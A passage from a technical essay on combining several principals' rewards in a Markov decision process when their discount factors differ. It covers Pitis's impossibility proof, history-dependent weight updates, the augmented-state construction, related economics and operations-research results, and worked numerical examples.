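V_Σ(s, aΠ) − V_Σ(s, aΩ) = w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

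We can also start from the aggregate's own Bellman equation. The difference before the action is then γ_Σ times the aggregate's difference after the action, and Harsanyi's theorem turns that later difference into a weighted sum:

V_Σ(s, aΠ) − V_Σ(s, aΩ) = γ_Σ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

Both calculations use the same two weights, although one applies them before the action and the other after it. Time invariance is what permits this. Subtracting one result from the other leaves

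w₁(γ₁ − γ_Σ)D₁ + w₂(γ₂ − γ_Σ)D₂ = 0,

and this must hold for every pair of continuations, including lotteries over policies.

Now choose two continuations that principal 2 values equally but principal 1 does not. Then D₂ = 0, and the equation reduces to w₁(γ₁ − γ_Σ)D₁ = 0. Neither w₁ nor D₁ is zero, so γ_Σ = γ₁. Next choose two continuations that principal 1 values equally but principal 2 does not. The same reasoning gives γ_Σ = γ₂. Both results can hold only if γ₁ = γ₂.

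Lotteries provide the two comparisons. We can plot each continuation as a point, with its value to principal 1 on the horizontal axis and to principal 2 on the vertical. A lottery between two continuations lies on the line segment joining them. If three continuations form a triangle, a horizontal line through the corner of middle height meets the opposite side at a lottery that has the same value as the corner for principal 2 but a different value for principal 1. A vertical line gives the other comparison in the same way.

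### The proof with factors of 0.5 and 0.9

In the work-and-play example, suppose the agent plays on the first day and then chooses among three continuations: playing for ever (worth 1 to the play objective and 0 to the work objective), working for ever (0 and 3), or playing once more before working for ever (0.5 and 2.7). These pairs of values form a triangle, because a coin toss between the first two plans is also worth 0.5 to the play objective but only 1.5 to the work objective.

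The table compares "play once, then work" with three alternatives. The combined gains use equal weights. The last column gives the γ_Σ needed to turn the gain judged on day two into the gain judged on day one.

| Alternative | Gain to play objective | Gain to work objective | Combined gain, day two | Combined gain, day one | γ_Σ required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between playing for ever and working for ever | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.9 |
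| Work for ever with probability 0.9, otherwise play for ever | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Work for ever | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.1 |

There is a gain only on the work objective in the comparison with the coin toss, and only on the play objective in the comparison with the other lottery. The aggregate therefore has to use work's discount factor in the first comparison and play's in the second. A compromise factor of 0.7 values the day-one gains at 0.84 and 0.28, which is too low for work and too high for play.

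Changing the weights doesn't help. In each of the first two rows, only one objective contributes to the combined gains, so its weight multiplies both gains and cancels out of their ratio.

The last row shows the reversal that makes the agent procrastinate. No positive factor can turn a gain into a loss, so here the conflict changes which plan the agent prefers, not just how strongly it prefers it. Such reversals exist for any positive weights. If an impatient principal 1 gains from a change of plan and a patient principal 2 loses, one step of delay reverses the ranking whenever the weighted loss is less than the weighted gain but more than γ₁/γ₂ times that gain. In the example, γ₁/γ₂ is 5/9, or about 56%, and the loss of 0.3 is 60% of the gain of 0.5.

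### What the assumptions contribute

The proof needs both weights to be nonzero. If the play objective had zero weight, its requirement would reduce to 0 = 0, and a factor of 0.9 would satisfy the other requirement.

The third policy matters because a single reward and factor can fit the values of two continuations. Suppose the agent could only play for ever or work for ever from the second day on. With equal weights, these continuations are worth 1 and 3 on day two. If the agent plays on day one, the complete plans are worth 1 and 3.2. A reward of −0.1 for play and a factor of 1.1 reproduce both values, since −0.1 + 1.1 · 1 = 1 and −0.1 + 1.1 · 3 = 3.2. (The axioms permit a factor above 1 on a single step.) Now add the continuation "play once, then work", which is worth 3.2 on day two. The same formula gives 3.42 for the complete plan, but its true value is 3.18.

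Three distinct policies are still not enough for the proof if the points representing the principals' values for them fall on one line. A lottery that leaves one principal indifferent may then leave the other indifferent too, in which case the proof fails. Unrestricted domain requires the aggregation method to also handle principals whose values form a triangle.

A difference in patience is enough to produce the triangle, even if the principals like the same things. Alice and Bob receive identical payments from the hotel, but expanding at once is worth (11, 2) to them, waiting a year is worth (10.33, 3.67) and never expanding is worth (9, 4.5), and these three points don't lie on a line.

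Jackson and Yariv reached a similar conclusion without lotteries or the expected-utility axioms behind them, which suggests that neither is the source of the problem. They studied groups that choose a common stream of consumption without risk, and required the collective utility function to be smooth and to respect unanimous preferences. If members' discount factors differ, any such function that is also consistent over time must follow the preferences of one member, or of several members with the same preferences. Their definition of consistency includes time invariance, which Pitis's proof also assumes.

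Jackson and Yariv also compare disagreement about discounting to disagreement about probabilities. If we treat dates as possible states of the world, suitably scaled discount weights behave like their probabilities, and Mongin had shown that differing probabilities are hard to combine into a common one. The parallel helps explain why averaging discount factors fails, but the settings differ too much for either result to imply the other.

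### Variable and equal discounts

Letting the aggregate discount vary by state and action does not avoid the contradiction, because the whole proof concerns what follows a single action in a single state. Wherever the triangle exists, γ_Σ(s, a) would still have to equal both principals' discount factors for that state and action, even if a designer chose it separately for every pair.

The problem disappears when the discount factors are equal, because setting γ_Σ = γ₁ = γ₂ makes both terms of the equation zero for any continuations and any weights. The designer can then add the weighted rewards, even if the principals want different things. The shared discount can also vary between states, provided the principals agree on it for each state and action.

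Economists had found the same condition earlier. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, showed that social preferences that respect the Pareto principle, ignore the past and stay consistent over time can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Preferences are stationary if adding the same first step to two streams never changes their ranking. As Jackson and Yariv note, each person in Zuber's setting can consume a separate stream, while their own result covers groups that have to share one. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, showed that a weighted sum of utilities with constant weights is consistent over time only if everyone has the same discount factor.

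Nearly equal factors make the conflict rarer but do not satisfy the theorem's condition. With factors of 0.90 and 0.91, one step of delay reverses a ranking only if the weighted loss to the patient principal is between 98.9% and 100% of the weighted gain to the impatient one. This range widens with the delay because the ratio of the factors compounds. For a choice thirty steps ahead, it runs from 72% to 100%, so a small difference in patience can still reverse rankings for an agent that plans far ahead.

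### What follows for one given pair

Because the theorem assumes unrestricted domain, it proves only that no method works for every set of principals. It doesn't rule out a method that works for most sets, and a designer usually has one particular set in mind. But the equation in the proof applies to any given pair of principals. No aggregate preference for that pair meets the requirements if their discount factors differ after some action, both weights are nonzero, and the continuations form a triangle.

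Triangles are hard to avoid when the agent can return to the same state. Suppose two plans from a state differ in value by D₁ for one principal and D₂ for the other. If an action leads back to that state, the agent can also postpone both plans by a step, which changes the differences to γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂. Unless D₁ or D₂ is zero, unequal discount factors change the ratio of the differences, so the points for these four plans can't all lie on one line. The proof therefore applies to two principals with unequal discount factors in any state where the agent can choose to stay, as long as each principal cares which plan the agent follows from there.

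A pair does not constrain γ_Σ if the agent has no choices left. Alice and Bob value the expanded hotel differently, for example, but there is only one way to continue from it, so D₁ and D₂ are both zero and the equation holds for any γ_Σ.

A Markovian reward can also work when the agent faces a single decision that never recurs and the principals prefer the same ending. Suppose the agent will choose once between two endings, and one of them is worth 4 more to Alice and 2 more to Bob. With equal weights, the combined difference is 6 when the agent chooses and 3.33 a year earlier, which gives a discount factor of 5/9 for that year. The factor for the year before that is 3/5. Both lie between Bob's 1/3 and Alice's 2/3, and a Markovian reward with a variable discount can use them if the state shows how far away the decision is.

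Disagreement about a single decision rules out some weights. Suppose the hotel can expand only after exactly one year. At that point, expanding is worth 2 more to Alice than never expanding and 2.5 less to Bob. With equal weights, the combined difference is −0.5, but a year earlier it is +0.5, so neither is a positive multiple of the other. This reversal occurs whenever Alice's weight is between 0.625 and 1.25 times Bob's. Outside that range, the combined preference doesn't reverse, because the same owner's interest prevails at both dates.

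Even when the theorem applies to a pair of principals, a Markovian reward may still lead the agent to the best plan, because the theorem concerns the complete ranking of prospects. If a day of play were worth 0.2 instead of 0.5, working from the start would maximize the sum of values, and a reward of 0.2 for play and 0.3 for work would lead the agent to do that. The reward would still rank some of the worse plans incorrectly, which matters if the best one becomes unavailable.

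*Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (Milgrom, 2024) examines what a fixed group can get from a stationary policy, without assuming a combined reward. Arrow had proposed the result to Milgrom with environmental policy in mind. Suppose everyone has a different discount factor and every state can follow every other in one step, whatever the agent does. If a stationary policy is efficient in every state, meaning that no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody, then it is the same person's favourite policy in every state.

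An efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the group members' values. One step later, the same policy must also maximize a sum in which each person's weight is multiplied by the ratio of their discount factor to the highest discount factor among those with any weight. Since the policy is stationary, the argument repeats at every step. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the impatient member's relative weight falls to 0.3% of its original level after ten steps. In the limit, only the most patient person with any weight counts.

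Milgrom's definition of efficiency is too weak for this conclusion because it compares a policy only with other stationary policies and mixtures of them. In the work-and-play example, tossing a coin every day would count as efficient under this definition, although it is not optimal for either objective. The proof also needs comparisons with plans that change over time. The daily coin toss is then no longer efficient, because playing once and then working is just as good for the play objective and scores 1.2 higher on the work objective.

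Milgrom describes exceptions that match those above. If several people share a discount factor, the policy can serve a weighted sum of their interests. If the states fall into two groups and the agent can't move between them, the policy can follow a different person's wishes in each. If no state can occur twice, the state can encode the date, so an efficient policy can favour impatient people early and patient people later.

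## How weights that change with the past restore consistency

The impossibility proof uses the same weights before and after an action, and only time invariance justifies this. If the agent may weight its principals differently after different histories, it can satisfy all four axioms, and the equations in the proof show how the weights have to change.

### The assumption that keeps the weights constant

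In 2019 Pitis gave several justifications for assuming time invariance, under the name "Markov preference". One can restrict the inquiry to the agent's first decision. The usual definition of an optimal policy in an MDP also implies the assumption. Many agents cannot violate it. DQN, for example, is a program that learned to play video games and has no memory of earlier play. A designer can also make the assumption true by including enough of the past in the agent's state. None of these justifications shows that an agent with several principals ought to ignore the past.

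An agent only chooses between prospects that begin in its current state, so Markov preference alone does not explain how to compare prospects that begin in different states. Pitis therefore imagines an extra state before the start, from which the agent chooses among lotteries over prospects in all states. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society from an "original position", without knowing their place in that society. The extra state is part of the history, so under Markov preference the agent can disregard it after making the comparison. Pitis adds that the choice is not entirely imaginary, because a designer can set an agent's internal state to anything and may be unsure which history that state represents.

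Comparisons of this kind force the weights to be the same everywhere. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the work-and-play agent begins on day one or day two. Under lottery A, if the agent begins on day one, it plays once and then works, and if it begins on day two, it works forever. Lottery B swaps the two plans. The state is the same on both days, so both lotteries give an even chance of each plan, and each lottery is worth 0.25 to the play objective and 2.85 to the work objective. Pareto indifference then requires the agent to be indifferent between A and B. But an agent that wants to play on day one and work on day two must prefer A, because A gives it the plan it wants however the coin lands.

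The agent never faces this coin toss while it is running, so it can give up such comparisons and still settle every decision it actually faces. This is how Pitis avoids the impossibility result.

### New weights after every action

The agent now ranks historical prospects (h, Π), where h is the history up to the present state, instead of prospects (s, Π). It has a separate ranking for each history and compares only plans that continue the same history. Harsanyi's theorem still implies that each ranking is given by a weighted sum of the principals' values, but the weights can differ between histories.

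Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights before an action, and w₁′ and w₂′ the weights after it. As in the impossibility proof, D₁ and D₂ are the differences in value between two continuations for the two principals. The two ways of calculating the aggregate's difference before the action now give

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_Σ(w₁′D₁ + w₂′D₂).

Two continuations that differ only for principal 1 give w₁γ₁ = γ_Σw₁′, and two that differ only for principal 2 give w₂γ₂ = γ_Σw₂′. The old and new weights no longer have to cancel, so the new weights can absorb the difference between the discount factors. Dividing one equation by the other gives

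w₂′/w₁′ = (w₂γ₂)/(w₁γ₁).

The equations determine only this ratio, because doubling both new weights and halving γ_Σ changes nothing. The simplest choice is γ_Σ = 1, which gives the update rule

w_i′ = w_i · γ_i(s, a).

Each principal's weight after any history is then its starting weight multiplied by all the discount factors it has applied so far. Pitis's Theorem 5 states that aggregate preferences built this way satisfy all four axioms after every history if each principal's preferences satisfy the first two.

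Each ranking is based on a weighted sum of the principals' expected values, so it satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. After the update, the weighted difference between two continuations is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂, the same as before the action, so the ranking cannot reverse. The rule works for any discount factors. Because those factors are positive, a weight that starts nonzero never reaches zero.

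The update depends on the state and the action but not on the next state. If the hotel had good and bad years, for example, Alice's and Bob's weights would be the same after a bad year as after a good one.

### Work and play with the new weights

Suppose both objectives start with a weight of 1. On day two the play objective has a weight of 0.5 and the work objective 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 2.7 = 2.68. The agent works, as it planned to, and the margin of 0.02 is the same as on day one.

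With the new weights, the combined gains on day two are 1.08, 0.20 and −0.02, the same as on day one. A single discount factor, γ_Σ = 1, therefore fits all three comparisons, which required factors of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1 in the impossibility proof. On later days the weights favour work even more, so the agent keeps working and earns the full 3.20.

Pitis introduces this solution by saying that the agent must track past play so that repeated play earns no reward. But in this example, the weights depend only on the date, because each objective applies the same factor to both actions.

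In the hotel example, Bob's weight halves relative to Alice's every year because his discount factor, 1/3, is half of hers. The table keeps Alice's weight at 1, since only the ratio matters, and shows the combined value of each plan from each year onward, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Bob's weight | Expand at once | Wait one year, then expand | Wait two years, then expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
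| 0 | 1 | 13.00 | 14.00 | 14.11 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 12.00 | 12.17 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 11.50 | 11.25 | 10.94 |

At the start, the best plan is to wait two years. In year 1 it is to wait one more year, and in year 2 it is to wait no longer. Weights that depended only on the current state could not produce this plan, because the hotel is in its old state in all three rows.

### Time consistency and time invariance

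Economists had worked out the same rule for constant discount factors. Millner and Heal argue that earlier work on group decisions had conflated time consistency (their term for dynamic consistency), time invariance and stationarity.

The household of Constantine and Patience shows the difference. With equal weights, it prefers 10 units of enjoyment today over 15 tomorrow, but 15 the day after tomorrow over 10 tomorrow. The table shows what each property implies for tomorrow's choice between 10 units at once and 15 a day later.

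| Property | Requirement | Household's choice tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Time consistency | Tomorrow's ranking agrees with today's ranking of the same options | Wait for 15 |
| Time invariance | Tomorrow's ranking agrees with today's ranking of options equally far off | Take 10 |
| Stationarity | Today's ranking stays the same if both options move a day later | None implied, as today's rankings already violate it |

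Yoram Halevy pointed out in 2015 that any two of these properties imply the third. Each one requires two of three rankings to agree, so if two properties hold, all three rankings agree. The household's preferences are not stationary, so they cannot be both time consistent and time invariant.

Jackson and Yariv took time invariance for granted in their inconsistency theorem. Millner and Heal drop it and show that a weighted sum of values is consistent over time exactly when principal i's weight at date t is

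w_i(t) = w_i(0) · γ_i^t / Σ_j w_j(0) · γ_j^t.

These are Pitis's weights for constant discount factors, scaled to add up to 1. The weighted sum is time-invariant exactly when the weights never change. Before scaling, the household's weights tomorrow are 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience. With these weights, each option has the same total as it does today, so the household waits as planned.

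*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) distinguishes two possible objectives for tomorrow, one with the same form as today's and one that is what remains of today's objective once today is over. For one person with a constant discount factor, the two differ only by a constant multiple. When a group's members have different discount factors, the second objective requires the updated weights.

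The rule also follows from a model that does not assume it. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, studied a group that pools its capital and decides each period how much to save and how to share the rest. If the group allocates consumption efficiently, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing, its members' weights follow the rule.

Millner and Heal also question what Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment showed. The subjects chose once between fixed payment streams and never reconsidered after time had passed. Their choices are strong evidence against stationarity but do not show whether the subjects would have abandoned a plan. Millner and Heal find some support for changing weights in a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. Preferences that were both consistent and time-invariant did not fit the study's data, but consistent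 preferences with changing weights fit considerably better.

### How much of the past matters

Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences: can we ignore the past?* shows that social preferences that respect the Pareto principle can be consistent and independent of history only if each person's utility is additive and the social welfare function is a linear combination of these utilities. Real preferences are unlikely to meet these conditions.

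Hayashi (2015), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, distinguishes the effect of elapsed time from the effect of how well each person has fared. If the combined value is a plain weighted sum, the consistent weights follow the rule above, so they depend on the date but not on anyone's past fortunes. If it also reflects a concern for equality, the weights shift from people who have already done well toward those who have not. Within the class of welfare functions Hayashi studies, any consistent preference must depend on the date, past fortunes, or both when discount factors differ.

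Hayashi also objects that consistency is too easy to satisfy as a standard. Someone might want a double portion of cake today and equal portions from tomorrow on, and still want equal portions when tomorrow comes. The plan never changes, but nothing explains why today deserves the double portion. One could say the same of an agent that gives its principals equal weight only on its first day.

Hayashi requires the judgement to take the same form at every date but allows the weights to change. Pitis's rule meets this requirement because the aggregate value is a weighted sum after every history and the same rule always updates the weights. However, weights that are equal at one date do not stay equal. A designer who wants to treat Alice and Bob equally therefore has to choose the date at which their weights are equal, and the four axioms do not determine which date that should be.

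A similar rule deals with disagreement about probabilities. When an event occurs, Hayashi's rule for a plain weighted sum multiplies each person's weight by the probability they had assigned to that event, so people gain influence when their predictions come true. The update for time preferences multiplies each person's weight by their discount factor instead.

### Should the weights change?

Millner and Heal show that a person's weight can fall over time without the agent treating that person as less important. An agent that applies the changing weights to future utility makes the same choices as one that applies constant weights to each person's lifetime utility, discounted to the starting date. The agent's next action can't change past utility, so past utility doesn't affect which action is best. In the work-and-play example, the weights of 0.5 and 0.9 convert day-two values into day-one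 values, and both objectives still count equally in the day-one total.

We cannot tell from the principals' own choices whether this is the right way to count. A person with a constant discount factor is both time-consistent and time-invariant, so their behaviour does not show which property a group should keep. Millner and Heal conclude that the choice between the two properties is normative, and use two examples to argue that it depends on who is in the group.

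In one, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends much of hers over the next ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returned after ten years would give Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their remaining shares equal again. A time-consistent planner would not redistribute the money. Millner and Heal expect most people to find that fairer, because the date of the inheritance is a natural starting point and Ada has already enjoyed her share.

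In the other case, a country discovers oil that will last for generations, and the citizens alive at each time decide how much to extract. Each generation consults its own members' opinions about the future, and past and future generations have no say. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes what would happen here more realistically, though they do not claim that it would be right.

Hayashi accepts consistency but thinks an earlier plan is not enough to justify a later decision. In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper sings all summer and begs the ant for food in winter. Telling the grasshopper to starve "because we decided that before" gives it no reason that applies now. Hayashi wants the later judgement to be a fresh assessment of everyone's welfare that takes the past into account. An agent that serves the same two people throughout, like the hotel's, is closer to the case of the twins.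 Even there, the rule steadily shifts influence towards the more patient owner.

### What Pitis adds

Millner and Heal, Pakhnin, and Alcalá study consumption streams without risk, and each person in their models has a constant discount factor, so the date is all the agent needs to know about the past. Pitis applies the rule to an agent whose actions affect what happens next, and lets each principal's discount factor depend on the state and the action. The weights can then depend on what the agent has done as well as on how many steps it has taken. Uncertainty alone does not distinguish Pitis's result, because Zuber and Hayashi also consider it.

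Suppose the hotel agent can keep the old hotel running under either a one-year or a two-year contract, and signing either one counts as a single action. A one-year contract multiplies Alice's weight by 2/3 and Bob's by 1/3. A two-year contract multiplies them by 4/9 and 1/9. Either way, when the contract ends, the hotel is in its old state and the agent has taken one step. But after the one-year contract, Bob's relative weight is 1/2, so the agent should wait another year. After the two-year contract, it is 1/4, so the agent should expand at once. The agent can't decide between these from the state and the step count alone. It also has to know how much each owner has discounted along the way.

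## Carrying the weights in the agent's state

The agent needs different weights after different histories, but it doesn't have to store the histories. Pitis replaces them with one number per principal, the accumulated factor y_i, which is the running product of the principal's discount factor divided by the aggregate discount γ_Σ. Adding these factors to the environment's state gives an augmented state in which a Markovian reward is enough.

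### The construction

The designer picks starting weights w_i and a positive aggregate discount γ_Σ(s, a) for each state and action. The agent then proceeds as follows.

1. Before the first step, set every y_i to 1.
2. On taking action a in state s, receive the reward Σ w_i y_i R_i(s, a), summed over the principals.
3. Multiply each y_i by γ_i(s, a)/γ_Σ(s, a).
4. Discount everything that comes later by γ_Σ(s, a), and return to step 2.

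To see that this reproduces the weighted sum of values, take any sequence of states and actions and look at the reward after t steps. Let G_i be the product of principal i's discount factors over those steps, and G_Σ the product of the aggregate discounts. Then y_i = G_i/G_Σ, and seen from the start the reward counts as

G_Σ · Σ w_i (G_i/G_Σ) R_i = Σ w_i G_i R_i.

The aggregate discount cancels, leaving each principal's reward multiplied by their starting weight and discounted at their own rate. Summing over all steps and taking expected values gives V_Σ = Σ w_i V_i exactly. This holds for every policy, so the construction ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones.

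The state, the accumulated factors and the action determine both the reward in step 2 and the next accumulated factors, and the environment's transitions are unchanged. The augmented problem is therefore an ordinary MDP, although it usually has infinitely many states. The reward is still non-Markovian in the original state, because the same action in the same state earns different rewards at different values of y_i.

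A program that runs the construction has to receive each principal's reward separately, because their relative weights keep changing. It doesn't need transition probabilities, because the factors depend only on what has already happened.

Pitis states as a corollary that an aggregate preference over prospects in the augmented state can satisfy all four axioms. Like the possibility theorem behind it, the corollary holds only for plans that start from the same augmented state. The principals don't care about the values of y_i themselves, so comparing lotteries over different augmented states brings back the conflict with Pareto indifference seen in the coin toss between day one and day two.

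### How much memory it saves

Storing whole histories of length H could increase the number of states to the order of (|S| + |A|)^H, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The work-and-play example has only one state but 2³⁰ possible histories after thirty days, or about 1.07 billion, and the play objective's accumulated factor is the same after all of them.

The saving is large even when discount factors vary, because a product doesn't depend on the order of multiplication. If there are two kinds of step with different discount factors, y_i after thirty steps depends only on how many steps of each kind the agent has taken, so it can have at most 31 values. The designer can also avoid tracking one principal's y_i by setting γ_Σ equal to that principal's discount factor, which keeps y_i at 1.

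### Work and play in the augmented state

Both objectives start with a weight of 1. If γ_Σ is 0.9, the work objective's weight stays at 1 and the play objective's is multiplied by 5/9 each day. If γ_Σ is 0.5, the play objective's weight stays at 1 and the work objective's is multiplied by 1.8 each day. The table shows the reward for each action.

| Day | Play (γ_Σ = 0.9) | Work (γ_Σ = 0.9) | Play (γ_Σ = 0.5) | Work (γ_Σ = 0.5) |
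|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 1.750 |

Under either discount, play yields more on the first day and work yields more from the second day on. On day two, work yields 1.08 times as much as play in both cases. Playing once and then working is worth 0.5 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.20 with the first discount and 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … = 3.20 with the second.

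The agent has to keep its accumulated factors from one day to the next. If it reset them to 1 every night, it would repeat the first row of the table every day and play forever.

### Choosing the aggregate discount

The axioms don't determine γ_Σ, and Pitis mentions several ways to choose it. One is to use the highest individual discount factor, which is 0.9 in this example. Then no ratio γ_i/γ_Σ is greater than 1, so the accumulated factors never grow and the rewards stay bounded. If discount factors vary by state and action, the designer can use the highest one for each state and action.

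A lower γ_Σ gives the same totals but awkward numbers. At 0.5, the reward for a day of work on day 31 is about 13.7 million, and the discount is about one billionth. Setting γ_Σ to 1, as in the simplest form of the update rule, keeps the rewards small, but the standard proof that repeated use of the Bellman equation converges relies on a discount below 1.

Another option is to rescale the weights after every step so that they add up to 1. This makes γ_Σ the weighted average of the principals' discount factors. For work and play, γ_Σ is 0.7 on the first day, 0.757 on the second and 0.806 on the third, and it approaches 0.9 as the weight shifts to work. The joint discount factor of Constantine and Patience's household follows the same formula.

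A changing γ_Σ does not make the agent inconsistent, provided each value applies only to its own step. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, the agent applies one factor to its entire future today and another to all of it tomorrow. With a factor of 0.95, it prefers a reward of 110 at step four to 100 at step three, but if the factor then drops to 0.75, it prefers the 100. Gan and colleagues treat such an agent as a series of players in a game against their later selves.

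Pitis calls the choice of γ_Σ a normative question, leaves it unanswered, and warns against accepting a value just because it seems to work. Every choice of γ_Σ leads to the same plan, because an agent choosing its next action never compares values after different histories. But γ_Σ sets the scale for that comparison, and other uses of the weights depend on that scale.

The choice of γ_Σ affects how much the agent's current weights count when they are averaged with new ones. Suppose that after ten days somebody averages them with new weights of 1 for play and 1 for work. With γ_Σ = 0.9, the current weights are 0.003 for play and 1 for work, and after averaging, play has half the weight of work. With γ_Σ = 1, the current weights are 0.001 for play and 0.349 for work, and after averaging, play has 74% of the weight of work.

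### When a clock is enough

If every principal has a constant discount factor, the accumulated factor after t steps is

y_i = (γ_i/γ_Σ)^t.

Each principal's weighting factor changes only with elapsed time, so the agent can store the step number and compute all the factors from it. This is why Bahmani and colleagues use only a step counter. Their method multiplies each principal's gains by that principal's discount and adds the results without further discounting, which is equivalent to setting γ_Σ to 1.

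A step counter is enough even if the discount factors vary, as long as the ratio between any two principals' factors is the same in every state and for every action, because only the relative weights affect the agent's choices. Feinberg and Shwartz note that in reliability engineering, discounting can represent a system's random lifetime. In that case, an action that makes the hotel more likely to close for good lowers Alice's and Bob's factors in the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change.

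The hotel's one-year and two-year contracts do not meet this condition, but a calendar would still be enough, because Bob's relative weight halves every year regardless of how the contracts divide the time.

A clock is not enough if the discount depends on what the agent does. Suppose the play objective's factor is 0.5 after a day of play, as before, but 0.9 after a day of work, because someone who has only worked still looks forward to playing. The work objective's factor is always 0.9. With γ_Σ = 0.9, a day of work leaves the play objective's accumulated factor unchanged, and a day of play multiplies it by 5/9. The accumulated factor therefore depends on how many days the agent has played, not the date. The first day of play gives a reward of 0.5 whenever it comes, the second gives 0.278, and work always gives 0.3.

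The best plan is still to play once and then work, for a total of 3.20. Now suppose that, with probability 1/2, an emergency forces the agent to work on the first day and never recurs. The state on day two is the same either way, but the agent should work only if it has already played, and otherwise should play. Its total after an emergency is then 0.3 + 0.9 · 3.20 = 3.18, and its expected total over both cases is 3.19.

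A policy that uses only the state and the date must treat the two cases alike on day two, and the best such policy earns 3.18. The loss is small with these numbers, but knowing the date cannot remove it, because the agent also has to know whether it has already played.

### The precursor in operations research

For constant discount factors, operations researchers already had this construction. The theory goes back to *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, which Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz published in 1994. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, writes the construction out in full. Let β₁ be the largest of the discount factors β₁, β₂, … and r_k the reward that goes with β_k. The new state is the pair (x, n), where x is the old state and n the number of steps taken. The new discount factor is β₁, and the new reward is

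Σ (β_k/β₁)ⁿ r_k(x, a), summed over k.

This is Pitis's construction with γ_Σ = β₁ and accumulated factor (β_k/β₁)ⁿ. Both problems have the same policies and give each policy the same value from the start. The enlarged problem has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and in the original problem that policy depends on time.

Carmon also allows discounting that isn't exponential, as long as some exponential curve bounds it from above. A common model of impatience, with discounts 1, δβ, δβ², δβ³ and so on, meets this condition. Hyperbolic discounting, where the discount after n steps is a power of 1/(1 + αn), falls too slowly. A principal who fits the impatience model would be inconsistent over time even if the agent served no one else, and the construction then follows the ranking that principal held on the first day.

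Discounts that depend on the state and action also predate Pitis's work. Feinberg and Shwartz trace them to models in which steps last different lengths of time, and they cite work by Karl Hinderer in which the discount depends on the complete history. The operations researchers assumed the weighted sum, whereas Pitis derives it from axioms.

### Learning with the extra input

With constant discount factors, a learner can keep a separate table of values for each time step. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, study problems in which rewards, transitions and discounts may change with time. They prove that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, still converges if its table has a time index. The table grows in proportion to the horizon, the step after which the learner ignores rewards.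 Ignoring those rewards distorts values most near the horizon and least at the earliest steps.

Chen and Allen tested this on a small grid where strong winds come and go depending on the time step. Q-learning with a time index found the best route, but ordinary Q-learning failed. They also extended the policy gradient theorem, which underlies many neural network methods, but left designing and testing such methods to future work.

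*Decoupling Time and Risk* does use neural networks. It corrects an earlier method by William Fedus and colleagues, who approximated hyperbolic discounting by combining values learned under several exponential discount factors. This is mathematically the same as serving several principals who receive identical rewards but differ in patience, like the owners of the hotel. Fedus and colleagues had overlooked that the best policy depends on time. An agent with a time-dependent policy earned more reward, both in a simple environment and on Atari video games. The experiments do not cover principals who want different things.

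When discounts depend on actions, the network needs the accumulated factors themselves as inputs, and these can become extremely small. In the original work-and-play example with γ_Σ = 0.9, the play objective's factor is about 0.00000002 after thirty days. The network can usually treat this as zero without harm, since the weighted reward is negligible too. But if the most patient principal is indifferent between two actions, the other principals' preferences determine the choice, and their relative weights matter however small they are. Using the logarithm of each factor keeps the inputs distinguishable, though the network still has to learn tiny differences in value.

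The agent could also take rescaled weights as input. These always lie between 0 and 1 and keep the ratios on which the agent's choices depend. *AMOR* (2025), a method for controlling character movement, trains a single policy that takes the weights of its objectives as input, sampling them at random during training from all combinations that add up to 1. Its objectives share one discount factor, so differences in patience never shift the weights. If the factors differed, the weights would also have to change during each training run, or the network would learn values for a future in which they stay fixed.

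Other recent work on discounting addresses different problems. *AdaGamma* (2026) has the agent learn a state-dependent discount factor, which suits a factor that is only a training setting but not one that represents a principal's patience. The usual Bellman recursion works only if discounts for successive delays multiply and the rule is the same at every date. For problems without these properties, *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) proposes a different optimization method, which requires a differentiable simulator or a learned model of the environment. Principals with constant but unequal factors don't require that method, because once the step number is part of the state, the combined reward has a single constant discount and the usual recursion applies.

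## Computing the best plan, and what a memoryless policy loses

Adding the step number to the agent's state produces an MDP with infinitely many states, too many for a computer to work through. But *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that if the original states and actions are finite, some optimal plan is stationary from some step N onward. Feinberg and Shwartz also give an algorithm that bounds N in advance, which leaves only a finite problem to solve.

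### How long the plan can keep changing

An impatient principal's future rewards are discounted faster than a patient one's. After enough steps, even a small loss to the most patient principal outweighs anything the others could gain, so the optimal plan from then on is to follow the policy that is best for that principal alone. The algorithm, as Carmon describes it, finds a time step by which this point must have been reached. Let γ₁ be the highest discount factor, and let each principal's rewards already include the aggregation weight.

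1. Solve the MDP for the most patient principal alone, and list the optimal actions in each state.
2. Find the smallest mistake ε, which is the least that this principal can lose by taking one action not on the list and acting optimally afterwards.
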